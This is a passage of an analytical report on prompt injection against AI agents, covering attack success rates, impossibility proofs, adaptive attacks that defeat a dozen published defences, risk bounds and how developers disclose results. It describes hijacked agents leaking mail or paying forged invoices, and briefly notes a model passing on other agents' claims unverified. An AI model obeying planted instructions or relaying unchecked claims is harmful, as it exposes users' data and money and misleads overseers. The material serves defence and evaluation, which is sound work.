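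If the assistant asks whether to pay the cleaning contractor $4,900, the employee sees the same false invoice the assistant saw. Asking helps if the employee knows that no deep clean took place or is willing to call the contractor to check. Otherwise, the employee approves the payment without knowing whether the company owes it. Bhatia and Neuman recommend requiring more confidence for actions that are harder to reverse, which would reserve people's attention for steps such as bank transfers.

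### Judging as well as a careful person

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds and gift cards. Customers may lie about a missing refund or make threats, and the employer expects some of them to succeed, so it gives the worker rules and uses systems that limit how much any customer can receive. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human in the agent's position would have and applying the same ones to the agent. It expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but says using one may not always be feasible or affordable.

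In December 2025, OpenAI had more loosely compared prompt injection to online scams and social engineering, which nobody has fully solved either. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls this misleading because scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, which people can learn to overcome, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in the models. The article argues that OpenAI is responsible for fixing that flaw and that the comparison shifts the responsibility to users.

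The criticism is correct about crude attacks. A recruiter who found "approve this candidate" hidden in a CV would not mistake it for an order from the boss, and a model that does has a defect that people lack. But the false invoice could deceive an accounts clerk just as well, because the clerk can't see whether the cleaning took place either. Part of the objection also doesn't apply to the customer-service comparison, in which the company that deploys the agent is responsible for limiting the damage and users don't have to be more alert.

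The comparison leaves out one disadvantage of agents, which is that many organisations use the same few models, so a message that deceives one agent may deceive many. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian refined emails against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and sent the best of them, unchanged, to three other models. These emails worked in 63 to 93 per cent of cases.

Better judgement still helps. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had already handled some legitimate requests from a sender, the share of that sender's out-of-scope requests it carried out fell from 29.9 to 7.0 per cent. False claims also don't always work. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* cites an experiment by Thornton in which comments claiming that someone had already audited a piece of code made no significant difference to the verdicts of eight models. Those models could read the code themselves, whereas an assistant checking a bill for office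 cleaning may have only the invoice. It might notice a wrong reference number or an odd phrase, which would force attackers to forge more carefully, but it can't tell whether anyone cleaned the office if an honest invoice would have read the same.

Making a model less likely to follow instructions in outside text can also make it worse at processing that text. In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested 48 configurations on tasks such as translation, where the model should process an injected instruction as ordinary text without obeying it. The model that preserved the text best did so 96.5 per cent of the time, but its security score was 47.8 per cent. The most secure defences scored 99.3 per cent for security but preserved the text 71 to 74 per cent of the time. No configuration did well on both measures, though a better model might.

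### What the impossibility proofs establish

Several papers from 2026 each prove that a particular kind of defence cannot be perfect. None proves that every agent can be hijacked.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, study models that process instructions and untrusted text through the same internal representations. They want a model's decisions about tools and refusals to stay the same when an attacker changes only the encoding of a text, for example by adding a meaningless string. To guarantee this, the model would need a reliable way to recognise untrusted text. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error in telling them apart from their representations is

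½ (1 − *TV*)

where *TV* measures how much the two sets of representations differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. The researchers argue that they do overlap, and that training can cover only finitely many encodings. They conclude that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee the property.

This means training can't certify a model as safe, which is weaker than saying that every model has a flaw an attacker can find. In the researchers' small test, neither of two models obeyed any of five attacks. The theorem doesn't apply to policy software outside the model, or to designs that keep instructions and data in separate channels. Even a model that met the standard perfectly could pay the false invoice, because the standard allows decisions to depend on what a text says.

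*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) considers a wrapper that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. A computer-checked proof in the paper shows that no such wrapper can simultaneously give similar prompts similar rewrites, leave safe prompts unchanged and make every result safe. Suppose each prompt has a danger score that varies smoothly, and a prompt is safe if it scores below a threshold. Some safe prompts score as close to the threshold as anyone likes, and the wrapper leaves them all unchanged. Because it gives similar prompts similar rewrites, it must also leave some prompt exactly at the threshold unchanged, and that prompt is not safe.

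That prompt is only borderline. To show that clearly unsafe prompts also get through, the researchers need further assumptions about how steeply the danger rises. The theorem does not cover better training, new architectures, output checks, human review or filters that reject prompts outright.

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that when a model can produce any text, software can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if an algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. An algorithm can check for banned phrases, but it cannot decide in every case whether a program will break a rule about what it does when it runs, so every guard for such a rule makes infinitely many mistakes. The theorem does not set a minimum error rate in practice. The researchers also prove that software can exactly enforce a ban on named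 actions if it sees every action and can stop it.

Software can enforce the rule "never pay more than $5,000" exactly, but it can't do the same for "never pay for work that nobody did", because even unlimited computing power would not reveal whether the contractor came. Of these results, only Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem deals with this kind of missing information.

### What "no architecture can eliminate it" means

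Suppose a permitted action is right only if some fact is true, and the agent learns whether it is true only from content an attacker can write. If neither the agent nor its controls can verify the fact, and a false report can look the same as a true one, no combination of models and software can take the action whenever it is right and refuse it whenever it is wrong.

A future model that separated instructions from data perfectly would fix the problem David C warns about in current models. It would prevent attacks such as the resignation letter, where the planted text was unrelated to the user's request. It would not help with the false invoice, because the assistant has to read and rely on invoices to do its job.

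The claim does not apply to closed tasks or predict how often attacks will succeed. The company can either have someone confirm every job before the assistant pays, which adds work, or let the assistant pay based on an email, in which case the company could lose up to $20,000 a day to good forgeries until someone notices.

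## Measuring the risk that remains

A company that lets an assistant pay invoices from email will want to know how often attacks succeed and how much a successful one could cost. Developers report the frequency as an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that make an agent do what the attacker wants. This rate depends heavily on the test. In 2026 Anthropic published rates for one model, Claude Opus 5, that ranged from zero to 91 per cent.

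### What the rate counts

To measure how often attacks succeed, a tester gives an agent an ordinary task, plants an attack in something the agent will read, and checks whether the agent does what the attacker intended. If *s* out of *n* attempts succeed, the success rate is *s*/*n*.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 counts an attack as successful when the model follows an injected instruction. The cleaning contractor's false invoice contained no instruction, so an agent that paid it would not raise the attack success rate. A low rate is therefore good evidence that an agent resists injected instructions, but weak evidence that it can recognise false information.

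An attack's success rate also depends on which attempts testers count. In browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5 and three older models, Anthropic counted only the attacks that each model encountered, which makes the comparison between models fairer. A criminal who plants hostile text on a hundred websites would have a lower success rate per site than the measured one, because agents would never visit some of the sites.

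The same test can produce two very different success rates. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.68 per cent of attempts, but at least once in 27 of the 40 scenarios (67.5 per cent). The lower figure is the chance that a single attempt works, averaged over the scenarios. The higher figure matters more to a company whose attacker can keep trying.

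Rates also vary with the environment the agent works in, such as a programming tool, a web browser or a desktop that it operates by clicking and typing. According to VentureBeat, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without added safeguards. When the model operated a graphical desktop with extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before acting, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

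Whether Fable 5.1 was safer on coding or desktop tasks depended on the type of attack, so coding agents can't be assumed to be generally safer. When testers used a fixed list of attacks, the attacks succeeded within 15 attempts at a rate of 4.1 per cent on desktop tasks and 0.3 per cent on coding. When they used an automated attacker, 0.07 per cent of attempts succeeded on desktop tasks and 9.26 per cent on coding.

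### How training and classifiers lower the rate

Developers train models on tasks that contain planted attacks and reward them for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker. This works only if the training attacks are good enough to expose weaknesses. People can't write enough of them, so OpenAI built an automated attacker, described in *GPT-Red* (2026). GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which models improve by competing against each other. OpenAI uses the weaknesses GPT-Red finds to strengthen new models before wider release.

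Newer models aren't always more resistant to prompt injection. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, Mowshowitz notes some backsliding and thinks the likely cause is that Anthropic removed training in this area to avoid making the model dishonest. Testers therefore have to measure resistance again for each release, and releases come quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), about ten weeks after Fable 5.1.

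Classifiers run alongside the model. Some, which Anthropic calls "probes," check tool results for injected instructions. Auto mode pairs these probes with the classifier that approves or blocks actions.

Better classifiers can reduce the risk more than a better model can. In the browser tests of Opus 4.5, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. With no safeguards, 8.0 per cent of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 and 13.8 per cent against the older Sonnet 4. Anthropic's original safeguards lowered the rate for Opus 4.5 only to 7.6 per cent, but improved ones, with better classifiers, lowered it to 1.4 per cent. The improved safeguards lowered Sonnet 4's rate to 2.0 per cent, well below the rate for Opus 4.5 with no safeguards.

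### Results from 2026

The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to hijack leading models, and builds a benchmark from the attacks they submit. Several developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, helped create the benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes a version with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The attackers aim for irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making payments. The benchmark favours attacks that worked against several models, so its attacks are harder to resist than a random sample of submissions.

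Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time on a single attempt and 2.0 per cent of the time within 15 attempts. Anthropic also tested the model with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, and with a set of browser attacks from professional testers. It repeated all these tests in September with some changes. The table shows results for Opus 5 with extended thinking. Except in the Gray Swan rows, each figure is the share of all attempts that succeeded.

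| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, July | 0.2% at one attempt, 2.0% within 15 | Not tested |
| Gray Swan benchmark, September | 0.4% at one attempt, 4.8% within 15 | Not tested |
| Coding, Shade, July | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Coding, Shade, September | 2.68% | 0.39% |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade, September | 90.93% | 18.21% |
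| Desktop, Shade, July | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Desktop, Shade, September | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Browser, July | 3.70% | 0% with auto mode |
| Browser, September | 2.09% | 0% with auto mode |

Opus 5's rate on the Gray Swan benchmark more than doubled between July and September because the test changed. Gray Swan expanded the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and Anthropic began running it with more of its product's ordinary behaviour switched on.

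That behaviour includes a safeguard unrelated to prompt injection. If a request seems to involve hacking, a classifier sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which is easier to hijack. Opus 4.8 answered 57 per cent of the coding requests meant for Opus 5 in September, which probably explains most of the rise from 0.56 to 2.68 per cent. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

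The same problem affects Fable 5.1. The stronger version of Shade succeeded in 56.87 per cent of attempts. The classifier had diverted the attacks that looked most like hacking to Opus 4.8, and every success came from one of that model's responses. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijacking, but it might not have resisted all of the diverted attacks.

Gray Swan also found that its earlier tests had mistakenly let the newer Claude models think in runs labelled "without thinking". In July, Anthropic gave Opus 5's rate without thinking on desktop tasks as 0.39 per cent. The September figure, with the correct setting, was 3.57 per cent, about nine times as high, though the use of Opus 4.8 for some requests may account for part of the difference.

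On the September version of the Gray Swan benchmark, Fable 5.1's attack success rates were 0.1 per cent for one attempt and 1.0 per cent within 15. The most resistant model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2 per cent within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24 and 53 per cent. Anthropic left out models that contestants had targeted in recent competitions, because attackers had tailored their messages to them. Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards.

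In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect attacks, up from 96.23 per cent. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent, an eighteenfold reduction. In October, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Sol, another model in the same family, resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attacks, which come through the user's side of the conversation, but that 2.87 per cent of indirect attacks succeeded. OpenAI's percentages and Gray Swan's come from different attacks, so they can't be used to rank the two companies' models.

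### Repeated attempts

Most attackers can try more than once. If every attempt had the same chance *p* of success, and no attempt affected another, the chance of at least one success within *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

because (1 − *p*)ᵏ is the chance that all of them fail. For Opus 5 in July, *p* was 0.2 per cent. With 15 attempts the formula gives 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or 3.0 per cent, but the measured figure was 2.0 per cent.

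Rounding explains some of the gap. A rate that rounds to 0.2 per cent could be as low as 0.15 per cent, which would give 2.2 per cent within 15 attempts. The rest exists because some scenarios are easier to attack than others, so an attacker who has failed several times is probably facing one of the harder ones.

Suppose, for example, that no attack ever works in 96 of 100 scenarios, and that each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success in the other four. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 0.2 per cent. Within 15 attempts, an attacker has a 54 per cent chance of succeeding in each of the four vulnerable scenarios, so the average across all 100 is 2.1 per cent.

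The gap between predicted and measured success rates widens when models are easier to attack. In the July test, single attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time. The formula predicts 38 per cent within 15 attempts, but Gray Swan measured 20.0 per cent. For Opus 4.6 on desktop tasks, the success rate per attempt was 17.8 per cent, so an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 200 attempts if all scenarios were alike. The measured rate was 78.6 per cent, which equals 11 out of 14 scenarios. Anthropic's later desktop tests used 14 scenarios, so three apparently withstood every attempt.

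A company deploying an agent therefore needs to know whether its use resembles the vulnerable scenarios. In the invented example, four companies in a hundred face a risk of 54 per cent and the others face none from these attacks, so no company faces the average risk of 2.1 per cent.

The formula can also underestimate the risk, because it assumes that attackers learn nothing from their failures. A person or program that studies each refusal and rewrites the message may do better on the tenth attempt than on the first. But repeated attempts also make an attacker easier to detect, as Anthropic points out.

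### When no attack succeeds

In July, no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode on across 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* described this as a possible solution to the problem, at least within Anthropic's own software. But the real success rate could still be above zero, and statisticians have a simple way to estimate how high it could be.

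If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce such a result at least 5 per cent of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For large *n* the solution is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 129 scenarios, this is 2.3 per cent. If auto mode's true failure rate were 2.3 per cent, a test of 129 scenarios would still find no failures about one time in twenty.

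The bound of 2.3 per cent is for the share of scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts would succeed. Treating Anthropic's 1,290 attempts as independent would lower the bound to 0.23 per cent, but the ten attempts in each scenario involve the same task and the same planted attack. If the first fails, the other nine probably will too, so 2.3 per cent is the safer bound.

Even this bound relies on the rule of three, which assumes that testers draw trials at random from the population they want to know about. Anthropic instead picked its scenarios by hand and made sure that the model always encountered the attack. This is harsher than ordinary browsing, where most pages contain no attack.

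In another respect, the test was easier to withstand than a real attack might be. Anthropic explains that testers developed the attacks in the September version against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then used them on the newer ones. Some still succeeded when the safeguards were off, but nobody had developed them against auto mode, as a serious attacker would. These two departures from random sampling bias the result in opposite directions by unknown amounts, so the real rate could be well below or well above 2.3 per cent.

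Better sampling would not fully solve the problem of measuring the remaining risk, because there is no fixed population of future attacks to sample from. Once attackers learn which messages fail, they stop sending them.

The September results show that an attack success rate of zero can depend on details of the test. Auto mode again stopped every attack on Opus 5, this time in 110 scenarios, and every attack on Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5. One attack succeeded against the older Fable 5, after the hacking classifier had passed the session to Opus 4.8.

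### Small rates and many users

A rate that seems negligible for one person can mean many hijackings across a popular product. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 million people use an email agent, and each agent reads one hostile message a month. If 0.1 per cent of those messages work, the expected number of hijackings is

20,000,000 × 1 × 0.001 = 20,000 a month

Cutting the success rate to 0.01 per cent would reduce successful attacks from 20,000 to 2,000 a month if the number of attempts stayed the same. But an emailed attack costs almost nothing to copy, and if attackers responded by sending ten times as many messages, the total would return to 20,000.

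The same average attack success rate can have different consequences depending on whether hijackings happen independently or all at once. Suppose the rate is 0.1 per cent. If every hostile message works on a random one in a thousand agents, a message sent to a million inboxes hijacks about a thousand agents. If instead one message in a thousand works on every agent and the rest work on none, most mass mailings fail completely, but an occasional one hijacks a million agents.

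Real agents probably fall somewhere in between, because many of them share a model. Anthropic warns in its card for Fable 5.1 that one email sent to a thousand inboxes could compromise every agent that summarises it. An attacker with their own account can also test messages in private and send only one that works, so the share of test messages that fail hardly matters to them.

### Attackers who adapt

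Fixed lists of attacks are easy to run and allow fair comparisons between models, but they measure resistance only to attacks that already exist. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. Both of Anthropic's cards cite *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, for the warning that a good score on a fixed list can give false confidence.

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, some meant for prompt injection and others for jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules:

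- Three changed the prompt. Spotlighting marks outside text as data, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text, and RPO adds a protective phrase found by automated search.
- Three trained the model to resist: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign.
- Four were filters that look for attacks: Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Data Sentinel gives the model a secret test task and checks that outside text doesn't distract it. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request hidden, and treats any action that still occurs as a sign of injection.

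The researchers used several general attack methods and adapted each to the defence being tested. Some methods used gradients, which measure how small changes to a text alter a model's output. Others used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, or had a language model propose variations and kept the most successful. People also competed to break the defences by hand. In each automated method, the attacker tries a message, scores the result and uses the score to write a better one.

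Attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests had found success rates near zero for the majority. Those tests had mostly used fixed attacks, or attackers who made little effort to adapt.

Some defences may fail less badly in use than they did in the paper, because the researchers had time, computing power and many attempts, and knew how each defence worked. The results also apply only to defences that depend on a model's judgement, not to deterministic controls such as a spending limit, which no wording can change. But a developer who reports an attack success rate near zero still needs to show that somebody tried hard to break the defence.

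Anthropic's newer coding test comes closer to this standard. It used a stronger version of the attacker Shade, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. In all 40 scenarios, this version succeeded against Opus 5 in at least one of 200 attempts, whether or not Anthropic had switched on its probes. The previous version had failed in every attempt in 13 of those scenarios against the same model without probes.

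Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it later attacked. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target has set up its agent, which is a fair reason not to read 91 per cent as a forecast. However, many companies use an agent with its default setup, and an attacker can buy the same product and practise on it, much as Radware did with ChatGPT. Anthropic says it will use the stronger attacker as its main coding test from now on.

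Tests with the stronger attacker also gave reason for caution about combining defences. If a model gives way to 10 per cent of attacks and a classifier misses 10 per cent, the rates can be multiplied to give a 1 per cent success rate only if the attacks that deceive the model are no more likely than others to get past the classifier.

The coding results suggest that this can't be taken for granted. Adding probes removed 80 per cent of the successful attacks against Opus 5, cutting the rate from 90.93 to 18.21 per cent. Against Sonnet 5, which resisted far more attacks without probes, they removed only 19 per cent, cutting the rate from 19.47 to 15.76 per cent. This may be because the attacks that succeed against a more resistant model look more like ordinary text, so the probes miss them too. The same concern applies to auto mode. As Anthropic says, an attack must get past both of its classifiers,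 but a plausible enough business request might pass both.

A test also stops being informative once most models pass it. Anthropic retired an earlier benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, in 2026 because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. OpenAI reports that its latest models have saturated commonly used robustness tests, meaning they score too close to the maximum for the tests to detect further improvement. Some of that progress is real, since attacks that once worked now fail, but two models that both score 99.9 per cent on an old test may differ greatly in how well they resist a new attack.

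New tests can find weaknesses that older ones missed. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and attacks based on methods seen in real incidents. PromptArmor says *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with any successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. As a security company, PromptArmor has an interest in finding such weaknesses, but a single verified success would disprove a claim that a model can't be hijacked.

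### From success rate to possible harm

An attack success rate counts each success once, whatever the damage, so adding a false calendar entry counts as much as sending out a company's payroll. For its September browser test, Anthropic also reported that all the successful attacks were in low-severity scenarios. But a developer can't know how serious the same failure would be for a particular customer, because that depends on what the customer has allowed the agent to do.

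The blast radius, or the most harm that the enforced controls would allow, supplies the missing information. If *N* attacks arrive, each succeeds with probability *p*, and no success can cost more than *B*, then

expected loss ≤ *N* × *p* × *B*

Suppose 2 per cent of attacks succeed in hijacking one company's payment assistant, which can spend no more than $20,000. Another company uses a better model, which is hijacked by only 0.1 per cent of attacks, but lets it move up to $5 million. The success rates and the $5 million limit are invented. The expected loss per attack is at most $400 for the first company and $5,000 for the second. Attacks on the second company succeed one-twentieth as often, yet each attempt could cost it more than twelve times as much on average.

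Access to more money would probably also attract more attacks, and more careful ones, which would raise *N* and *p*. A success rate measured on low-value test accounts may understate the risk for an agent with access to a company's main bank account.

To estimate the blast radius, an organisation lists everything the agent can read, change, pay for or send, and the limits that software enforces on each. It doesn't have to predict which messages will deceive the model, so the estimate doesn't change when somebody invents a new attack. The estimate may still be wrong. For example, a list of Claude Cowork's permitted destinations would not have revealed that the agent could send files to somebody else's Anthropic account.

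A company can do little about a model's attack success rate, *p*, except choose another model or turn on more safeguards. It can reduce the blast radius, *B*, directly, for example by lowering a spending limit or keeping a sensitive folder out of the agent's sandbox. Halving *B* lowers the bound on expected loss as much as halving *p* does, but only halving *B* also reduces the worst-case loss.

The $20,000 limit caps the payment assistant's daily loss from payments, and the company can decide whether it could bear that loss. The risk from mailbox access is harder to assess. If the assistant can read every message and also send email, one successful attack could disclose years of correspondence, and no daily limit can cap the cost of a leaked contract or medical record. The company could limit how many messages the assistant may open for each task, but the most damaging one might be among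 them.

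## How developers state the limits of their agents

A company can work out how much damage a hijacked agent could do, but it relies largely on developers for attack success rates. Developers publish these in blog posts, help pages and system cards (documents released with a model that report its safety tests and known limits). In *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, Samadi argues that the public can scrutinise a claim about a safety test only if it can see what the developer tested, what it compared the result with, which safeguards were on, how the attackers worked and what remains uncertain.

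The company with the payment assistant would want to know whether anyone had tested an agent that reads email and acts on it, and whether the safeguards used in that test are turned on in the product it is buying. It would also need to know which precautions the developer leaves to customers.

### What the companies admit

In November 2025, Anthropic opened its Chrome extension to all Max plan subscribers. In the announcement, it wrote that a 1 per cent attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent is immune. It said it was publishing its results to show progress, not to claim a solution. As an example of the threat, Anthropic described a supplier's email with invisible instructions for Claude to forward confidential messages. It also stated how many attempts its automated attacker had and gave success rates with and without safeguards.

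The 1 per cent figure is rounded. Anthropic's chart gives 1.4 per cent for Opus 4.5 and between 1.9 and 2.4 per cent for the other three models. The announcement leaves out what the successful attacks did and the share of environments in which at least one attempt succeeded. It also gives users no advice on reducing the risk.

In its December 2025 post on the Atlas browser, OpenAI called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and said it expected to work on the problem for years. It added that the nature of the problem makes deterministic guarantees difficult. The post announced a newly trained model and demonstrated the resignation-letter attack. OpenAI considers Atlas safer since the update, but the post gave no attack success rate from before or after it.

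A rate helps a customer compare products or estimate losses, although the next new attack may make it obsolete. OpenAI's prediction is a good reason not to rely too heavily on any low rate, but a customer can't use it to set a spending limit. Neither company distinguishes the attacks that better training could stop from those that will persist as long as agents act on outside information. A customer could read both statements and still expect a good enough model to reject the cleaning contractor's false invoice.

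Anthropic's May 2026 post on containment is more informative in one respect, because it reports failures in the company's own products. Under headings that begin "Risk we missed", Anthropic describes the settings files that ran before users had agreed to anything, the employee who passed on a phishing prompt, the files that left Cowork through an approved address, and the virtual machine that shut out customers' security software. It explains what caused each failure and, where it has a fix, describes it. Another company can use this account to check its own systems in ways that a success rate would not suggest, for example by asking what else an approved address would let an agent do.

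Anthropic chose which failures to describe. It does not say whether any customer lost files through Cowork or how long the attack route stayed open, and it credits the discovery to an unnamed third party. VentureBeat reports what appears to be the same attack, which PromptArmor demonstrated days after Cowork's launch. The attack worked even against Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time.

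### What the published tests cover

In June 2026, VentureBeat compared what four developers had published about prompt injection and found that no two disclosures matched. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 covered four settings in which an agent works: tool use, coding, desktop and browser. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only connectors, which link a model to outside accounts and services, and used attacks OpenAI already knew. Google published no injection rate for Gemini 3. Meta had tested its protective software on the public AgentDojo benchmark, where it cut the attack success rate from 17.6 to 1.75 per cent, but had not tested a finished agent.

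In the Gemini 3 model card, which VentureBeat quotes in an earlier comparison, Google calls Gemini 3 "our most secure model yet" and claims "increased resistance to prompt injections". It reports improvements over its previous models but gives no absolute attack success rates. Halving the rate could mean going from 40 to 20 per cent or from 2 to 1 per cent, and a customer would treat those two products very differently.

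The choice of units can also make a large change look small. OpenAI reported a robustness score, which is higher when fewer attacks succeed, of 0.963 for GPT-5.5, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4. If the score is the share of attacks the model resisted, the share that succeeded rose about eighteenfold, from 0.2 to 3.7 per cent. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI did not present the lower score as a step back, whereas Anthropic said openly that Opus 4.8 had done worse than its predecessor on coding.

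Customers were already using OpenAI's agents to browse the web and write code, so a result for connectors alone left out much of the agents' work. VentureBeat advises buyers to treat any surface without a published rate as untested. That is a sensible rule, though a developer may have run tests that it didn't publish.

OpenAI has since published more test results. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that by August OpenAI had added prompt-injection results to its GPT-5.6 card, and that these showed more successful attacks through tools and outside content than through chat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, includes a test by Gray Swan on coding, tool use and desktop tasks.

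The Astra card reports that Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect attacks in OpenAI's own test, which counted single attempts. It also reports a Gray Swan test in which an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time, down from 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results leave very different impressions, but they don't conflict because the second test allowed repeated attempts.

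Gray Swan's result is probably the better guide for a customer, because OpenAI trained Astra to resist its automated attacker, GPT-Red, and also used GPT-Red in its own test. OpenAI says that half the prompts in its jailbreak tests came from an attacker it had kept out of training, but it gives no such detail for prompt injection. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary released on the same day, contains neither figure and says only that Astra is "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than Sol.

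It can also be hard to match the safeguards in a test to those in a product. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gives browser rates of 3.7 per cent for the model alone and zero for the model with auto mode. It explains that Cowork's probes are always on, so a Cowork user who left auto mode off had the probes but not auto mode's classifier. Anthropic published no browser rate for that combination, though it presumably lay between the other two.

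The table compares five of these statements. None of its rates measures how often an agent acts on false information that contains no instruction.

| Statement | Injection results | Safeguards during the tests | Advice to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, browser post, November 2025 | Browser, with 100 attempts per environment | None, original and improved | None |
| OpenAI, Atlas post, December 2025 | No rates | No rates | Stay logged out where possible, check confirmation requests, give specific instructions |
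| Anthropic, containment post, May 2026 | One benchmark, with 1 and 100 attempts | Not stated | Match isolation to how well users can supervise the agent, and distrust unreviewed tools |
| Anthropic, Opus 5 card, July 2026 | Tool use, coding, desktop and browser, with up to 200 attempts | Off and on, but only off in Gray Swan's benchmark | None alongside the results |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra card, September 2026 | OpenAI's own attacks, and Gray Swan's with up to 15 attempts | On in Gray Swan's test, not stated for OpenAI's | None alongside the results |

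### Corrections and retired tests

The Astra card opens with a dated change log. OpenAI added six entries to it within four weeks of release. In one, OpenAI corrects health scores that came from a misconfigured test. In another, it says it removed a chart to reduce confusion. None changes the injection results.

On 9 September, OpenAI also added a warning about its tests of whether Astra respects restrictions, saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. In one test, Astra never attacked two services that testers had planted near very difficult hacking challenges, which OpenAI says is limited evidence about other tasks. A similar warning would be useful in the injection section, where OpenAI reports a score of 99.99 per cent on direct attacks.

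Anthropic has also corrected system cards after releasing them. The day after it released its Claude Mythos Preview card in April 2026, it removed a quotation that had come from a different model and corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group. In June, it corrected its Fable 5 card two days after release, mainly to fix minor errors such as charts that named the wrong model.

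These corrections reach only people who reopen the document. A company that chose a model because of the July card, before Gray Swan found that some of its injection tests had used the wrong setting, would still have the old figures.

Both companies have retired tests that their models nearly always pass. OpenAI dropped its "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling" tests for this reason. But GPT-5.5 had done worse than its predecessor on Connectors, and the Astra card has no score for that test, so readers have to take OpenAI's word that the weakness is gone. OpenAI could have avoided this by publishing a final score on the old test beside the first score on the new one. VentureBeat makes a similar point about Anthropic, which stopped reporting direct injection results in February 2026 because it considered indirect injection more relevant to businesses. Anthropic's reasoning is sound,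 but the change makes it harder to compare results from year to year.

Readers can allow for a gap in testing more easily if the developer points it out. For earlier cards, Anthropic had run a live competition in which outsiders attacked its newest model. Anthropic made Opus 5 available to customers while it was still setting up this competition, but it disclosed this in the model's card and promised to add the results.

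Anthropic also tried a way to catch omissions before publication. It gave another of its models, Mythos 5, access to many of its internal chat channels and asked it to compare a near-final draft of the card's alignment section with what staff had been discussing. Mythos 5's report described the section as honest but listed two main shortfalls, one of which was that the draft left out evidence that Opus 5, when directing other agents, could pass on their claims without verifying them. Anthropic revised the text in response. The review did not cover the injection results, and outsiders can't repeat it because they lack the internal records.

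### How accurate results become overstatements

Overstatements often arise when someone shortens an accurate result and leaves out a condition. The clearest example is when people take zero successful attacks in one test to mean that the agent is immune.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of 720 attacks succeeded against Opus 5, Fable 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on. Anthropic calls the evaluation independent. It commissioned the evaluation from Trajectory Labs, as it explains further down, but Trajectory Labs did not let Anthropic see the 72 scenarios in advance. Anthropic also cautions that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

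Some Anthropic staff were less careful in describing these limits. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as telling an audience the month before that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". After the results came out, Wu's colleague Thariq Shihipar suggested on Twitter that the post should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison uses "lethal trifecta" to describe an agent that can see private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out.

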